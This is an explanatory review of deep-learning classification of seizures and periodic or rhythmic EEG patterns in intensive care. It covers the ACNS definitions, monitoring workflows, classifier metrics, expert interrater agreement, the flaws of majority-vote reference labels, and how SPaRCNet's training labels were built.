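# Automated classification of seizures and periodic discharges in EEG against expert consensus, and what clinical deployment would require

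## EEG monitoring in intensive care and the patterns a classifier must name

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists use it to diagnose epilepsy, and intensive care units use it to find seizures that have no outward signs. Specialists read the recordings by eye, but researchers have also trained deep-learning classifiers, programs that learn from large numbers of labelled examples, to do part of the reading. These classifiers assign one of six labels to each ten-second segment of EEG: seizure, lateralized or generalized periodic discharges, lateralized or generalized rhythmic delta activity, or "other". Researchers usually score a classifier against the majority label, the one that most members of an expert panel chose for that segment, although the experts often disagree.

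### What the electrodes pick up

The current from a single neuron is too weak to register through bone and skin. Scalp EEG picks up the summed activity of large patches of cortex whose neurons fluctuate together, and even that amounts to only some tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). Small or deep seizures can therefore leave no trace in the recording, in which case no program that works from scalp EEG can detect them. *Consensus Statement on Continuous EEG in Critically Ill Adults and Children* (Herman, Abend and colleagues, 2015) cites a finding that only about 21% of simple partial seizures (seizures confined to one area, in a patient who stays conscious) changed the scalp recording.

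A technologist places the electrodes, usually about twenty, using the 10–20 system, named for the steps of 10% or 20% of the distance between landmarks on the skull. An amplifier measures only differences in voltage, so each trace on the screen, called a channel, shows one signal minus another. In a longitudinal bipolar montage, each channel shows one electrode minus the next one behind it, in chains that run from the forehead to the back of the head. In a referential montage, each channel shows one electrode minus a shared reference, often the average of all the electrodes. Readers switch between the two because a wave that is obvious in one can look small in the other.

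EEG readers describe traces by frequency, in hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, give 8 to 12 Hz as the resting rhythm over the back of the head in a healthy adult who is awake with eyes closed. They consider widespread delta activity (0.5 to 4 Hz) in an awake adult a hallmark of diffuse brain dysfunction. Many critically ill patients have this slow activity, and their recordings also contain artefacts from chewing, loose electrodes and bedside machines.

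### Why the recordings last for days

Most seizures in intensive care are nonconvulsive, according to *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* (Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal, 2024), a review for intensive care physicians. These seizures involve little or no movement, and the patient may only seem confused, or may be in a coma that brain injury or sedation would explain equally well. Drugs that paralyse the muscles remove even the subtle signs.

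How common these seizures are depends heavily on which patients a hospital monitors. Studies collected by Herman and colleagues found them in 8% to 48% of critically ill adults. The top figure comes from patients whose convulsive status epilepticus (a prolonged convulsive seizure) had apparently responded to treatment. Among patients with unexplained coma or altered consciousness and no earlier visible seizure, the figure was 8 to 10%. *Electroencephalogram Monitoring in Critical Care* (Tăuțan, Sarami and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader population of 34,773 adults who had any EEG during a stay at one of three Boston-area hospitals between 2009 and 2024. Software that searched their medical notes found seizures in 9.2%, generalized periodic discharges in 7.9%, lateralized periodic discharges in 5.2% and lateralized rhythmic delta activity in 3.7%. About 80% had none of the four. The rates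 are probably low because the cohort included patients on ordinary wards and many short recordings. About a quarter of the patients had less than an hour of EEG.

Seizures also come and go, so recordings need to be long. Herman and colleagues report that a recording of 30 to 60 minutes finds nonconvulsive seizures in only 45 to 58% of the patients in whom longer monitoring finds them, while 24 to 48 hours finds them in about 80 to 95%. They recommend at least 24 hours for most patients, and 48 or more for some who are comatose, sedated or already showing periodic discharges. These percentages are somewhat too high, because the denominator leaves out patients whose seizures began only after monitoring ended. Prolonged nonconvulsive seizures are associated with higher mortality and worse neurological outcomes, so clinicians want to find them quickly, though it is harder to establish whether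 treating them improves outcomes.

### Five patterns and a remainder

The pattern names come from the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society (ACNS), and *American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's Standardized Critical Care EEG Terminology* (Hirsch, Fong and colleagues, 2021) gives the current definitions. The name of each periodic or rhythmic pattern has two parts, one for the location and one for the type of activity.

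| Label | What repeats | Where | Rate and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Epileptiform (spike-like) discharges, or any pattern that clearly evolves | Anywhere | Discharges above 2.5 Hz on average, or evolution at any rate; at least 10 seconds either way |
| Lateralized periodic discharges (LPD) | Brief, usually sharp waveforms with a visible gap between them | One hemisphere, or both but consistently larger or earlier on one side | At least six cycles; no faster than 2.5 Hz if the run lasts 10 seconds or more |
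| Generalized periodic discharges (GPD) | Brief, usually sharp waveforms with a visible gap between them | Both hemispheres, synchronous and symmetric | At least six cycles; no faster than 2.5 Hz if the run lasts 10 seconds or more |
| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity (LRDA) | Slow waves with no gap between them | One hemisphere, or both but consistently larger or earlier on one side | At least six cycles, at 0.5 to 4 Hz |
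| Generalized rhythmic delta activity (GRDA) | Slow waves with no gap between them | Both hemispheres, synchronous and symmetric | At least six cycles, at 0.5 to 4 Hz |
| Other | Everything else | | |

A pattern still counts as periodic or rhythmic if the cycle length changes by less than half between most pairs of neighbouring cycles. "Consistently" on one side means in more than 80% of instances. A pattern that appears only over both frontal lobes still counts as "generalized" if the two sides are synchronous and symmetric.

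A pattern at 0.5 Hz takes twelve seconds to complete six cycles, so a ten-second segment is too short to establish that it meets the six-cycle minimum. This is one good reason to show raters some EEG on either side of the segment they are labelling.

The same difficulty is worse for seizures. The frequency criterion, more than 25 discharges in ten seconds, is easy to check, but evolution is harder. It requires at least two successive changes in the same feature: the frequency rises twice or falls twice by at least 0.5 Hz each time (from 2 to 2.5 to 3 Hz, say), the waveform takes on a new shape twice, or the activity spreads into or out of two electrode sites. Growth in amplitude alone does not count. Each stage must last at least three cycles and less than five minutes. A rater who sees only ten seconds from the middle of a slowly evolving seizure may therefore be unable to distinguish it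 from lateralized periodic discharges at 1.5 Hz.

The ten-second minimum for a seizure is also a convention. Hirsch and colleagues call it "clearly an arbitrary cutoff" and kept it after a nearly even vote. They define status epilepticus on EEG as at least ten continuous minutes of seizure, or a seizure burden (the share of the recording that seizures take up) of at least 20% in any hour. Twenty percent of an hour is 72 of its 360 ten-second segments, so a classifier's errors on single segments can add up or cancel out when its output is used to diagnose status epilepticus.

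The terminology also includes electroclinical seizures, which a program cannot identify from EEG alone. An electroclinical seizure is any EEG pattern, of any duration, that coincides with a definite clinical sign such as a twitching face, or that resolves along with the patient's symptoms after an intravenous antiseizure drug. Unchanging periodic discharges at 1 Hz do not meet the EEG criteria for a seizure, but they count as one if the patient's eyelid jerks in time with them. Labeling that segment "LPD" would correctly describe the EEG pattern but miss the seizure.

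The labelling scheme includes an "other" category, which the ACNS terminology does not define. This category covers normal activity, irregular slowing, near-flat recordings, isolated spikes and artefact. The six labels have no separate label for several patterns that the ACNS does define, including periodic discharges that occur independently in the two hemispheres, continuous spike-and-wave activity, and bursts of fast rhythmic activity too short to count as seizures. Raters have to assign these to the nearest label or to "other".

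Some misclassifications matter more than others because the patterns carry different seizure risks. Hirsch and colleagues summarise a multicentre cohort of almost 5,000 patients in which the seizure rate was highest with LPD, intermediate with LRDA and GPD, and lowest with GRDA. Mistaking LPD for GRDA could lead a team to stop monitoring a patient at real risk of seizures, whereas mistaking LPD for LRDA would probably change little.

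### Two continua with almost the same name

"Ictal" means during a seizure and "interictal" means between seizures. Many classifier studies place their labels on an ictal-interictal-injury continuum (IIIC), which runs from clear seizures to clearly non-seizure activity, with the periodic and rhythmic patterns in between. The word "injury" reflects a worry that these middle patterns may themselves harm the brain. Bitar and colleagues cite evidence that periodic discharges faster than 1 Hz can disturb local glucose metabolism, and that those faster than 2 Hz may leave tissue short of oxygen.

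The ACNS has its own "ictal-interictal continuum", and it is considerably narrower. Hirsch and colleagues reserve it for patterns that fall short of a seizure but have a reasonable chance of contributing to symptoms or to neuronal injury, and they treat the term as a synonym for "possible electrographic seizure". A pattern belongs there if it meets one of these conditions:

- periodic discharges or spike-and-wave activity averaging more than 1 Hz and up to 2.5 Hz over ten seconds;
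- the same kinds of activity at 0.5 to 1 Hz, if they fluctuate or carry a "plus" feature, which is superimposed fast, rhythmic or sharp activity that makes a pattern look more like a seizure;
- lateralized rhythmic delta activity faster than 1 Hz for at least ten seconds, again with fluctuation or a plus feature.

GRDA is never on this list. Hirsch and colleagues describe the whole concept as still under development and without broad consensus.

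Steady GPDs at 0.7 Hz with no plus feature lie only on the wider continuum, while LPDs at 2.4 Hz lie on both. Hirsch and colleagues say that patterns on the narrower continuum often warrant a trial of antiseizure medication. A six-way classifier gives steady LPDs at 0.7 Hz and LPDs at 2.4 Hz the same label. A clinician deciding on treatment also needs the frequency, the plus features and the behaviour of the pattern over time, which the label omits.

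### Who reads the recordings, and how soon

EEG in intensive care is recorded continuously but read only at intervals. "Monitoring", as Herman and colleagues use the word, does not usually imply real-time analysis. Technologists check the recording periodically for technical faults and changes in pattern, and an electroencephalographer, a physician with special training in EEG, should interpret it at least twice a day. The ACNS reporting minimum is similar. It calls for a reading of the first 30 to 60 minutes as soon as possible, a written report every day, and updates to the clinical team at least twice daily. On that schedule, a seizure that starts just after one reading could go unseen for nearly twelve hours unless a technologist or nurse catches it.

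Mahadeen, Zafar and colleagues (2024), in *EEG Monitoring Workflow and Resource Utilization*, surveyed the directors of US epilepsy centres. Technologists made the first review in real time at 28 of the 42 centres that replied. After hours, 35 centres had a single attending physician covering both the critically ill patients and the epilepsy unit. Only 29 could start a recording at any hour. Just 12.7% of the directors answered, and 34 of the 42 centres held the highest accreditation level, so ordinary hospitals presumably have less coverage. National figures are scarce, and Oliveira, Haneef and Kayal (2023), in *State-of-the-Art of Continuous EEG Monitoring in the United States*, knew of only one earlier national survey, from 2012.

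In the Boston cohort, the median time from admission to the first EEG recording was about 31 hours, and 31% of patients had their first EEG more than 72 hours after admission. Much of that time is not a wait for an EEG, since many patients deteriorate days into a stay. But someone has to attach the electrodes, and Tăuțan and colleagues note that timing could depend on whether a technologist was available, particularly after hours. ASET (2022), the US society of neurodiagnostic technologists, points out that where no technologist works overnight, the delay can last until the next day shift. Of 71 German intensive care units that answered the question in the *IGNITE Status Epilepticus Survey* (2022), 49 could repeat an EEG on weekdays mainly within core working hours, and 46 could not repeat one at all at weekends. Many patients never get an EEG. Bitar and colleagues describe a Canadian study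 in which 63% of the intensive care patients who met European criteria for continuous monitoring had none.

EEG readers are scarce partly because they take a long time to train. For physicians who interpret these recordings, Herman, Abend and colleagues (2015), in the second part of their consensus statement, suggest supervised experience with 500 EEGs and 100 continuous studies, alongside certification or fellowship training. A typical US neurology resident spends only 1.5 to 1.7 months on EEG rotations, according to *Curriculum Innovation* (2026), a paper on resident teaching, and around 60% of final-year residents say they feel confident reading an EEG. Demand has meanwhile grown. The same paper cites a more than tenfold rise in continuous EEG in US intensive care between 2004 and 2013, and the *Survey of Pediatric ICU EEG Monitoring*, with data from 2022, found three to four times as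 many children monitored per month as a decade before.

One response to limited EEG staff and equipment is to record for less time. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas system with five full-time EEG technicians and twelve machines across three hospitals. Under a validated score called 2HELPS2B, one hour of recording is enough for patients whose first hour puts them in the lowest risk group. Before the project, these patients were recorded for an average of 22 hours. After the team built the score into its reports, average monitoring time in low-risk patients fell by about 22.5%, and none of those patients had a seizure during monitoring. The sample was small (101 patients after the change), and the team could not rule out silent seizures after the electrodes were removed.

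Another response is rapid-response EEG, which uses fewer electrodes. One common headband has ten, and bedside staff can apply the electrodes in minutes. Rapid-response EEG covers less of the head, and it shortens the wait for electrodes but does not add people to read the recordings. Automated detection is meant to address the shortage of readers.

### How to measure a classifier

Suppose a program examines 10,000 segments, about 28 hours of EEG, and the experts' majority label is seizure for 100 of them. The counts in this example are invented.

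| | Experts: seizure | Experts: not seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags the segment | 90 | 495 |
| Program does not flag it | 10 | 9,405 |

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases, here 90 of 585, or 15%.
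- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, and guessing scores only as high as the pattern is common, here 0.01.
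- Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of all segments given a 70% chance of seizure, about 70% should turn out to be seizure.
- Kappa is agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance alone would give: observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement.

Because seizures are rare in this example, five flags in six are wrong even with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of only 5%. This rarity does not affect AUROC, because neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate depends on how common seizures are, but it sharply lowers AUPRC. It also lowers kappa. The program and the experts agree on 95% of the segments, but since nearly all segments are "not seizure", two raters flagging at random at the same rates would agree on 93%, and kappa is 0.25.

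## How often expert readers agree

Classifiers are trained and tested against experts' votes, so disagreement among the experts makes both the training labels and the test answers uncertain. The main evidence on how often experts agree about the six labels is *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023). Thirty experts from 18 institutions, all with subspecialty training in clinical neurophysiology, independently labelled ten-second segments. The 50,697 segments came from 2,711 EEGs that Massachusetts General Hospital recorded for clinical reasons between 2006 and 2020. The median expert scored about 6,300 segments, the least active 1,002 and the most active 45,267.

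On average, two experts gave a segment the same label 52% of the time, and an expert matched the group's consensus 65% of the time. Jing and colleagues describe the corresponding kappas, 0.42 and 0.61, as moderate and substantial agreement, terms conventionally used for the ranges 0.41 to 0.60 and 0.61 to 0.80. Even with substantial agreement, the average expert differed from the consensus on about one segment in three. For seizures alone, *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower pairwise kappa of 0.34.

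### Working the kappa backwards

Rearranging the formula for kappa (κ) gives the chance agreement behind Jing and colleagues' pairwise figures:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.52 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.10 / 0.58 ≈ 0.17

Chance agreement is about one in six, the rate at which two people would match if they picked at random from six equally likely labels. This is the lowest rate possible for two raters who use the labels in the same proportions, because favouring any label produces more accidental matches. The experts therefore probably used all six labels about equally often. If so, the segments are very unlikely to have been a random sample of intensive care EEG, where "other" would be far more common than the rest.

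This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over many experts and patterns, and one division probably cannot undo the averaging exactly. The same calculation for agreement with the majority gives 0.04 / 0.39, or about 10%, which is lower than two raters with matching habits could reach.

The mix of segments matters a great deal when comparing studies. In *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021), eight technologists and five neurophysiologists read 1,528 20-minute recordings. The two groups agreed 97% of the time about seizures and status epilepticus. Both are rare in ordinary short recordings, so most of that 97% is presumably agreement that neither was present.

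### One curve, many thresholds

Two readers can disagree because one sees patterns less clearly, or because they classify the same pattern using different thresholds. Jing and colleagues call these causes noise and bias, and tried to separate them.

For seizures, for example, each expert's choice among the six labels reduces to "seizure" or "not seizure". Comparing an expert's answers with the consensus gives one sensitivity and one false-positive rate, which together form a point on a graph, the expert's operating point. In the model, each segment gives the reader an impression of some strength, blurred by that reader's noise, and the reader answers "seizure" when the impression passes a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so a reader who lowered it gradually would trace a curve. A noisier reader would trace a lower curve, catching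 fewer seizures at any given false-positive rate. The points should therefore lie along one curve if the experts differ mainly in threshold, and scatter over several if the experts differ mainly in skill.

Jing and colleagues found that a single curve accounted for a median of 95% of the variation in the experts' operating points (range 93 to 98%). When they plotted positive predictive value against sensitivity, a single curve accounted for 75% (range 59 to 89%). The fit may be looser partly because positive predictive value depends on how many true cases a reader sees, and the experts read very different numbers of segments. Jing and colleagues conclude that experts vary mostly in their thresholds and much less in their expertise.

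Two equally skilled readers can disagree often just because they set different thresholds for calling a segment a seizure. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that readers' impressions of how seizure-like each segment looks form two bell curves of equal width, one for seizures and one for non-seizures, with centres two standard deviations apart. A cautious reader who sets the threshold two standard deviations above the non-seizure centre detects 50% of seizures and flags 2% of non-seizures. A liberal reader who sets it one standard deviation above that centre detects 84% and flags 16%. Both have an AUROC of 0.92, but they disagree about 34% of the seizures even if their impressions of every segment are identical.

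Readers on the same curve can still disagree about individual seizures. If two readers both set the threshold at one standard deviation and make independent errors, they have the same operating point but disagree about 27% of the seizures. The single curve shows that the experts are about equally noisy, but that noise could still be large. If everyone used the same threshold, some of the disagreement would disappear, but the curve doesn't show how much.

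Studies of interictal epileptiform discharges, the isolated spikes that occur between seizures, give similar results. Jing (2020) found that one shared model with an individual threshold for each expert accounted for about 80% of the experts' scores. Harid (2022) included less experienced readers and found separate curves, with a median area under the curve of 0.735 for novices, 0.852 for experienced non-experts and 0.891 for experts. So a single curve probably describes only readers with similar training. Yuan (2025) argues that similar exposure to EEG patterns during subspecialty training reduces readers' idiosyncratic reactions to particular features, but that their thresholds still differ.

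One can also express a reader's threshold as a single number. *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* (2023), the companion paper to the agreement study, describes a classifier called SPaRCNet, and its supplement gives the formula. For segments with at least ten votes, let x be the share of experts who voted for a pattern and y the share of such segments that one particular expert assigned to it. The model is

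log(y / (1 − y)) = log(x / (1 − x)) + θ

An expert with θ = 0 votes in line with the group. An expert with θ = 1 calls a seizure on 73% of the segments that split colleagues evenly, and an expert with θ = −1 does so on 27%.

If experts disagree mostly because they use different thresholds, a majority vote behaves roughly like a single reader with the panel's middle threshold, and the share of votes roughly measures how far a segment lies from the typical expert's threshold. The best argument for voting is that readers who over-call and readers who under-call cancel out. However, the middle threshold depends on who sits on the panel, and voting cannot correct a habit that all the readers share.

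### Why other studies found more agreement, or less

Agreement was much higher in tests of the 2012 ACNS terminology. Raters reached almost perfect agreement (a kappa above 0.80) on seizures, on both parts of a pattern's name, and on frequency and sharpness, and substantial agreement on some of the "plus" features. Gerber, Chapman and colleagues (2008), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of EEG Patterns in Critically Ill Adults*, tested an early draft and found moderate agreement on whether a rhythmic or periodic pattern was present and where it was, but only slight to fair agreement on the other terms. The systematic review *Unveiling variability* covers 62 papers on seizure detection and reports a kappa of 0.62 to 0.88 for experienced raters working from raw EEG, roughly twice the 0.34 that Jing and colleagues found.

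Part of the gap arises because a terminology test scores location and type separately. If two raters agree on each of these 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on the full name only 81% of the time. To assign a six-way label, raters must judge both at once, and also decide whether there is a pattern at all and whether it is a seizure.

Researchers also choose clearer examples for some tests than for others. Tesh, Zahoor and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Rater Reliability of EEG-Based Encephalopathy Grading*, selected 32 fifteen-second samples to illustrate 29 EEG features, and let participants consult teaching slides during the test. Nine experts scored a median of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference. But they recognised some features much less well, and identified only 65% of generalized periodic discharges without a triphasic (three-phase)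 shape. They missed these discharges in two samples where the periodicity was in doubt, for example because there were fewer than six cycles in a row.

Expert agreement can fall to chance level when a study includes only doubtful cases. In *Pitfalls in EEG Analysis in Patients With Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus*, kappa was 0.41 to 0.53 for confirmed cases and about zero for suspected ones.

Halford, Shiau and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-rater agreement on identification of electrographic seizures and periodic discharges*, set a task closer to everyday reading. Eight board-certified specialists marked the start and end of every seizure and every run of periodic discharges in one-hour recordings, and could change the montage and filters as they would at work. The 30 recordings came from 20 intensive care patients. The usual formula for chance agreement does not apply because neighbouring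 seconds of EEG resemble each other, so they estimated chance agreement by shuffling each reader's marks 10,000 times. Kappa averaged 0.58 for seizures and 0.38 for periodic discharges. Individual readers marked between 81 and 283 seizures, partly because three of the eight read only 20 of the recordings.

Halford and colleagues found better agreement on seizures than on periodic discharges, whereas in the 2023 study kappa was lower for seizures than overall. This is probably because Halford's readers had a whole hour of EEG, in which they could watch a seizure begin, evolve and stop, and all of the patients had a seizure in their clinical reports. Agreement on periodic discharges was also low partly because at least one reader marked representative examples instead of every run, and Halford and colleagues suspect that others lost concentration. Readers agreed more often on whether a recording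 contained any seizure (70%) than on individual seizures (57%). For periodic discharges, the figures were 54% and 31%.

Training seems to help, though the evidence is thin. Four of the eight readers had passed a certification test on the ACNS terminology, which concentrates on periodic and rhythmic patterns:

| Pairs of readers | Kappa, seizures | Kappa, periodic discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Both had passed | 0.66 | 0.47 |
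| One had passed | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Neither had passed | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The readers chose whether to take the test, and Halford and colleagues acknowledge that those who took it may already have shared a common approach from earlier research together. Other results are less encouraging. In a pilot for *Electroencephalography (EEG) for neurological prognostication after cardiac arrest and targeted temperature management*, four specialists applied the ACNS terminology to twenty EEGs and reached only moderate agreement on the presence and type of rhythmic and periodic patterns. In *Utility of Operational Criteria for Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges on EEG*, written criteria for spikes left experts' agreement practically unchanged, at 0.47 to 0.48 on Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that is less distorted when a pattern is rare.

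Speed is a further difficulty with longer recordings. In *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*, four reviewers read 76 six-hour recordings from 20 critical care patients in an average of 3.3 minutes per recording. Their agreement with the reference reading on rhythmic and periodic patterns varied widely by reviewer, from 0.45 to 0.72 on the AC1 scale.

Studies of children vary in the same ways. Fung, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Periodic and rhythmic patterns in critically ill children*, monitored 1,399 children and found rhythmic or periodic patterns in 142. One electroencephalographer located the first hour with a pattern, and two others then described it independently. The study therefore tested whether specialists describe a pattern alike, but not whether they would both have noticed it. For newborns, *Interrater agreement in the interpretation* reports good or very good agreement on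 seizures and background type, but a kappa below 0.20 for brief rhythmic discharges. Dereymaeker, Ansari and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement in visual scoring of neonatal seizures based on majority voting*, concluded that experts consistently agree on only the most robust seizure patterns, and that the make-up of the database affects the result.

### What a majority label leaves out

If ten experts vote on a segment, the majority label is "seizure" whether all ten vote for seizure or six vote for seizure and four for LPD. All 45 pairs of experts agree in the first case, but only 21 pairs (47%) agree in the second.

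An average of roughly 52% could come from very different patterns of voting. Every segment might split a little more clearly than six to four, which would make every label somewhat uncertain. Alternatively, a third of segments might be unanimous and the rest split four, three and three, in which case a third of the labels would be reliable and the others would mean very little. Distinguishing these patterns requires the vote distribution for each segment.

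Scoring against the majority label also counts all mistakes equally. A classifier that answers "LPD" on the six-to-four segment loses as much credit as one that answers "other" on the unanimous seizure, although four in ten specialists would agree with the first answer. SPaRCNet's developers describe the borders between seizures and LPD, GPD and LRDA as blurry. Some developers train on the vote shares, which preserves the information about expert disagreement.

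A "majority" label can be defined in more than one way. SPaRCNet's developers define the consensus label as the one with the most votes, but when they draw curves for a single pattern, they count a segment as positive if at least half the experts chose that pattern. A segment with four votes for seizure, three for LPD and three for LRDA therefore has a consensus label of seizure but counts as negative on the seizure curve. A segment with five votes each for seizure and LPD counts as positive on both curves.

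A panel of about ten raters is preferable because a small panel often gets the answer wrong by chance. The table shows how likely a randomly drawn panel is to reach the same yes-or-no verdict as the whole profession would, assuming that members vote independently.

| Share of all experts who would say "seizure" | One voter | Three voters | Eleven voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% |
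| 80% | 80% | 90% | 99% |

A majority of eleven voters is nearly always right in the clear case but wrong a quarter of the time in the close one. Panels of this size also give only a rough estimate of the vote share. Six "seizure" votes out of ten are compatible with anything from about 30% to a little over 80% of all experts choosing that label. SPaRCNet's developers set a minimum of ten votes per segment because earlier work suggested that about ten experts produce a stable consensus, but that work was on identifying spikes, which is simpler than choosing among six labels. Only 9,129 of the 50,697 segments reached the minimum.

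Scoring an expert against a consensus that includes their own vote can inflate their score. If a panel of three answers a yes-or-no question, any reader whose two colleagues disagree is automatically in the majority and is scored as correct. A classifier has no vote, so it doesn't get this advantage. The SPaRCNet study therefore scored each of 20 experts against the other 19. Removing the expert's vote changed 4.67% of the consensus labels overall, 7.62% of the seizure labels, 9.52% of the LRDA labels, 1.91% of the GPD labels and none of the "other" labels.

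Counting a reader's own vote in the consensus inflates measured agreement more when the panel is small. Alsherbini and colleagues had five to seven specialists review 604 recordings from a ten-electrode headband for status epilepticus. When they removed each reader's own vote, measured sensitivity fell by 12 to 15 percentage points for five of the seven readers (from 75% to 60% for two of them). The drawback is that each reader is then compared with a slightly different consensus, and the number of status cases ranged from three to eight depending on whose vote was removed.

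In the same recordings, the reference standard varied widely with the choice of readers. By majority vote of all available readers, eight of the 604 recordings met the ACNS criteria for status epilepticus. When Alsherbini and colleagues let every possible trio of readers decide by majority vote, the count ranged from 4 to 18. One reader identified only one of the eight cases and flagged no other recordings. Another identified all eight but also flagged about 14% of the remaining recordings, or roughly 80. The first reader appears to under-call status epilepticus and the second to over-call it.

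Overall agreement nonetheless looked excellent, with at least 80% of the readers agreeing on 582 of the 604 recordings. Only two of those 582 were cases of status epilepticus. Some of the authors work for Ceribell, which makes the headband and its detection software and benefits if human readers appear unreliable. The readers also had only eight channels and no clinical information. But the arithmetic would be the same whoever did the study, and it is a reason for caution about any test with a handful of true cases and three judges.

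Kong (2025) ran a mobile app contest in which eight experts and 1,534 other people, including physicians, students and nurse practitioners, answered 478,834 questions on the same six patterns. When every vote counted equally, the crowd did worse than the experts.

### Standards that do not rest on votes alone

Expert consensus is a natural reference for periodic and rhythmic patterns because the ACNS defines them by how they look. Careful measurement of frequency and symmetry could replace some of the voting, but the definitions don't depend on a hidden event that every expert could miss. A seizure, however, is an event in the brain, so even a unanimous panel can be wrong about whether one occurred.

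The Salzburg criteria, a published set of rules for diagnosing nonconvulsive status epilepticus, add clinical evidence to the EEG. Epileptiform discharges faster than 2.5 Hz are sufficient alone. Slower discharges, or rhythmic activity above 0.5 Hz, need further support from typical evolution, subtle movements such as twitching, or improvement of both the EEG and the patient after an intravenous antiseizure drug. A panel looking at ten seconds of EEG sees neither the drug response nor the bedside signs. Experts applying the criteria still have to judge frequency and evolution, so some disagreement remains. A failed drug trial is also hard to interpret, because the drug may sedate the patient.

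Electrodes inside the skull can detect seizures that do not appear on scalp EEG. *Using a standalone ear-EEG device for focal-onset seizure detection* took its 24 reference seizures from intracranial recordings and reported sensitivities of 95.8% and 79.2% for two reviewers. The reviewers could not influence the reference, so the gap between them is a real difference in performance. But surgeons implant these electrodes in few patients, mostly people being evaluated for epilepsy surgery and rarely comatose patients in intensive care, and the electrodes cover only the areas the surgeons chose.

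The remaining candidate for a reference standard is the patient's clinical course. Alsherbini and colleagues say that the ultimate truth would require the patient's history and both earlier and later EEGs. They left this information out partly from necessity and partly by choice, arguing that it would give experts an unfair advantage over an algorithm that lacked it. Researchers have already used this kind of standard for epilepsy in general. In *Noise in the diagnosis of epilepsy by experts*, Nascimento (2026) gave twenty epileptologists 50 case descriptions twice, at least 30 days apart. Video-EEG of the patient's typical attacks, or long-term follow-up, had already settled each diagnosis. About a third of the variation in the experts' final diagnoses was noise, which includes experts contradicting their own earlier answers.

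Following a patient over time can show whether they have epilepsy, and perhaps whether an episode was status epilepticus, but not whether a particular ten-second segment contained lateralized periodic discharges or the start of a seizure. A study that judged classifiers by clinical course would therefore have to score them on whole episodes, and would still need expert votes to label the segments.

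## How a classifier learns from expert votes

The best-documented classifier trained on expert votes is SPaRCNet (the "Seizures, Periodic and Rhythmic pattern Continuum" network). Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) built it from the same 50,697 segments as the agreement study and described it in *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*. Earlier programs had far fewer votes to learn from. The developers searched for detection algorithms studied in at least 50 people, including adults, and found 19 papers. Eight relied on one to three specialists to label the data, eleven did not report how many people had labelled it, and only one of the 19 covered periodic and rhythmic patterns as well as seizures.

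### What the raters saw and what the network sees

The raters worked in a web-based interface. Each one looked at 50 seconds of EEG and labelled the middle ten seconds, according to *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), which used the same data. Sun, Si and colleagues, who later trained a competing network on part of the data, report in *An Automated Classifier of Harmful Brain Activities for Clinical Usage* (2025) that raters could also consult a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, covering the five minutes before and after.

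SPaRCNet receives only the middle ten seconds, sampled 200 times a second, as a grid of 16 channels by 2,000 voltages. The channels come from the longitudinal bipolar montage, in four chains of four, with two chains over each hemisphere.

The votes reflect context that the network does not receive. When only that context distinguishes a slowly evolving seizure from periodic discharges, the network must assign the same label probabilities to both. At best, it can estimate how often raters chose each label for similar-looking stretches of EEG, and no amount of extra training data would remove that limit.

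### How 9,129 segments became 71,982

Jing and colleagues divided the segments into two tiers. The upper tier is the 9,129 segments that at least ten of 20 selected experts voted on. These experts all had fellowship training and had each labelled at least 1,000 segments. The lower tier has 30,628 segments, each with at least three votes from a wider group of 119 raters. Together the tiers hold 39,757 segments. The other 10,940 presumably had too few votes, or came from patients the developers had set aside for testing.

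The developers then enlarged both tiers without collecting more votes. They observed that EEG tends to stay the same for a while and then change, so they used a program to cut each recording into "stationary periods" within which the signal's power is roughly constant. The experts voted on the segment at the centre of a period, and every other segment in that period was given the same votes. This method, called label spreading, increased the upper tier from 9,129 segments to 71,982 and the lower tier from 30,628 to 111,095. The average upper-tier vote therefore covers 7.9 segments, or about 80 seconds of EEG if the segments do not overlap.

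An earlier paper from the same group, Jing, d'Angremont and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid annotation of seizures and interictal-ictal-injury continuum EEG patterns*, gives a rule for placing the cuts, and SPaRCNet presumably uses something close to it. The program chooses the cuts that minimise

J = Σ (power at each moment − mean power of its period)² + β × (number of cuts)

Each extra cut makes the periods more uniform and lowers the first term. The penalty β keeps the program from cutting everywhere.

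The program's weakness is that it uses only power, which in the SPaRCNet supplement's worked illustration is the total over four regions of the head. If discharges move from the left hemisphere to the right, or change shape but not strength, that total may barely change. The program then makes no cut, and the segments after the change are given the earlier label, which no longer fits.

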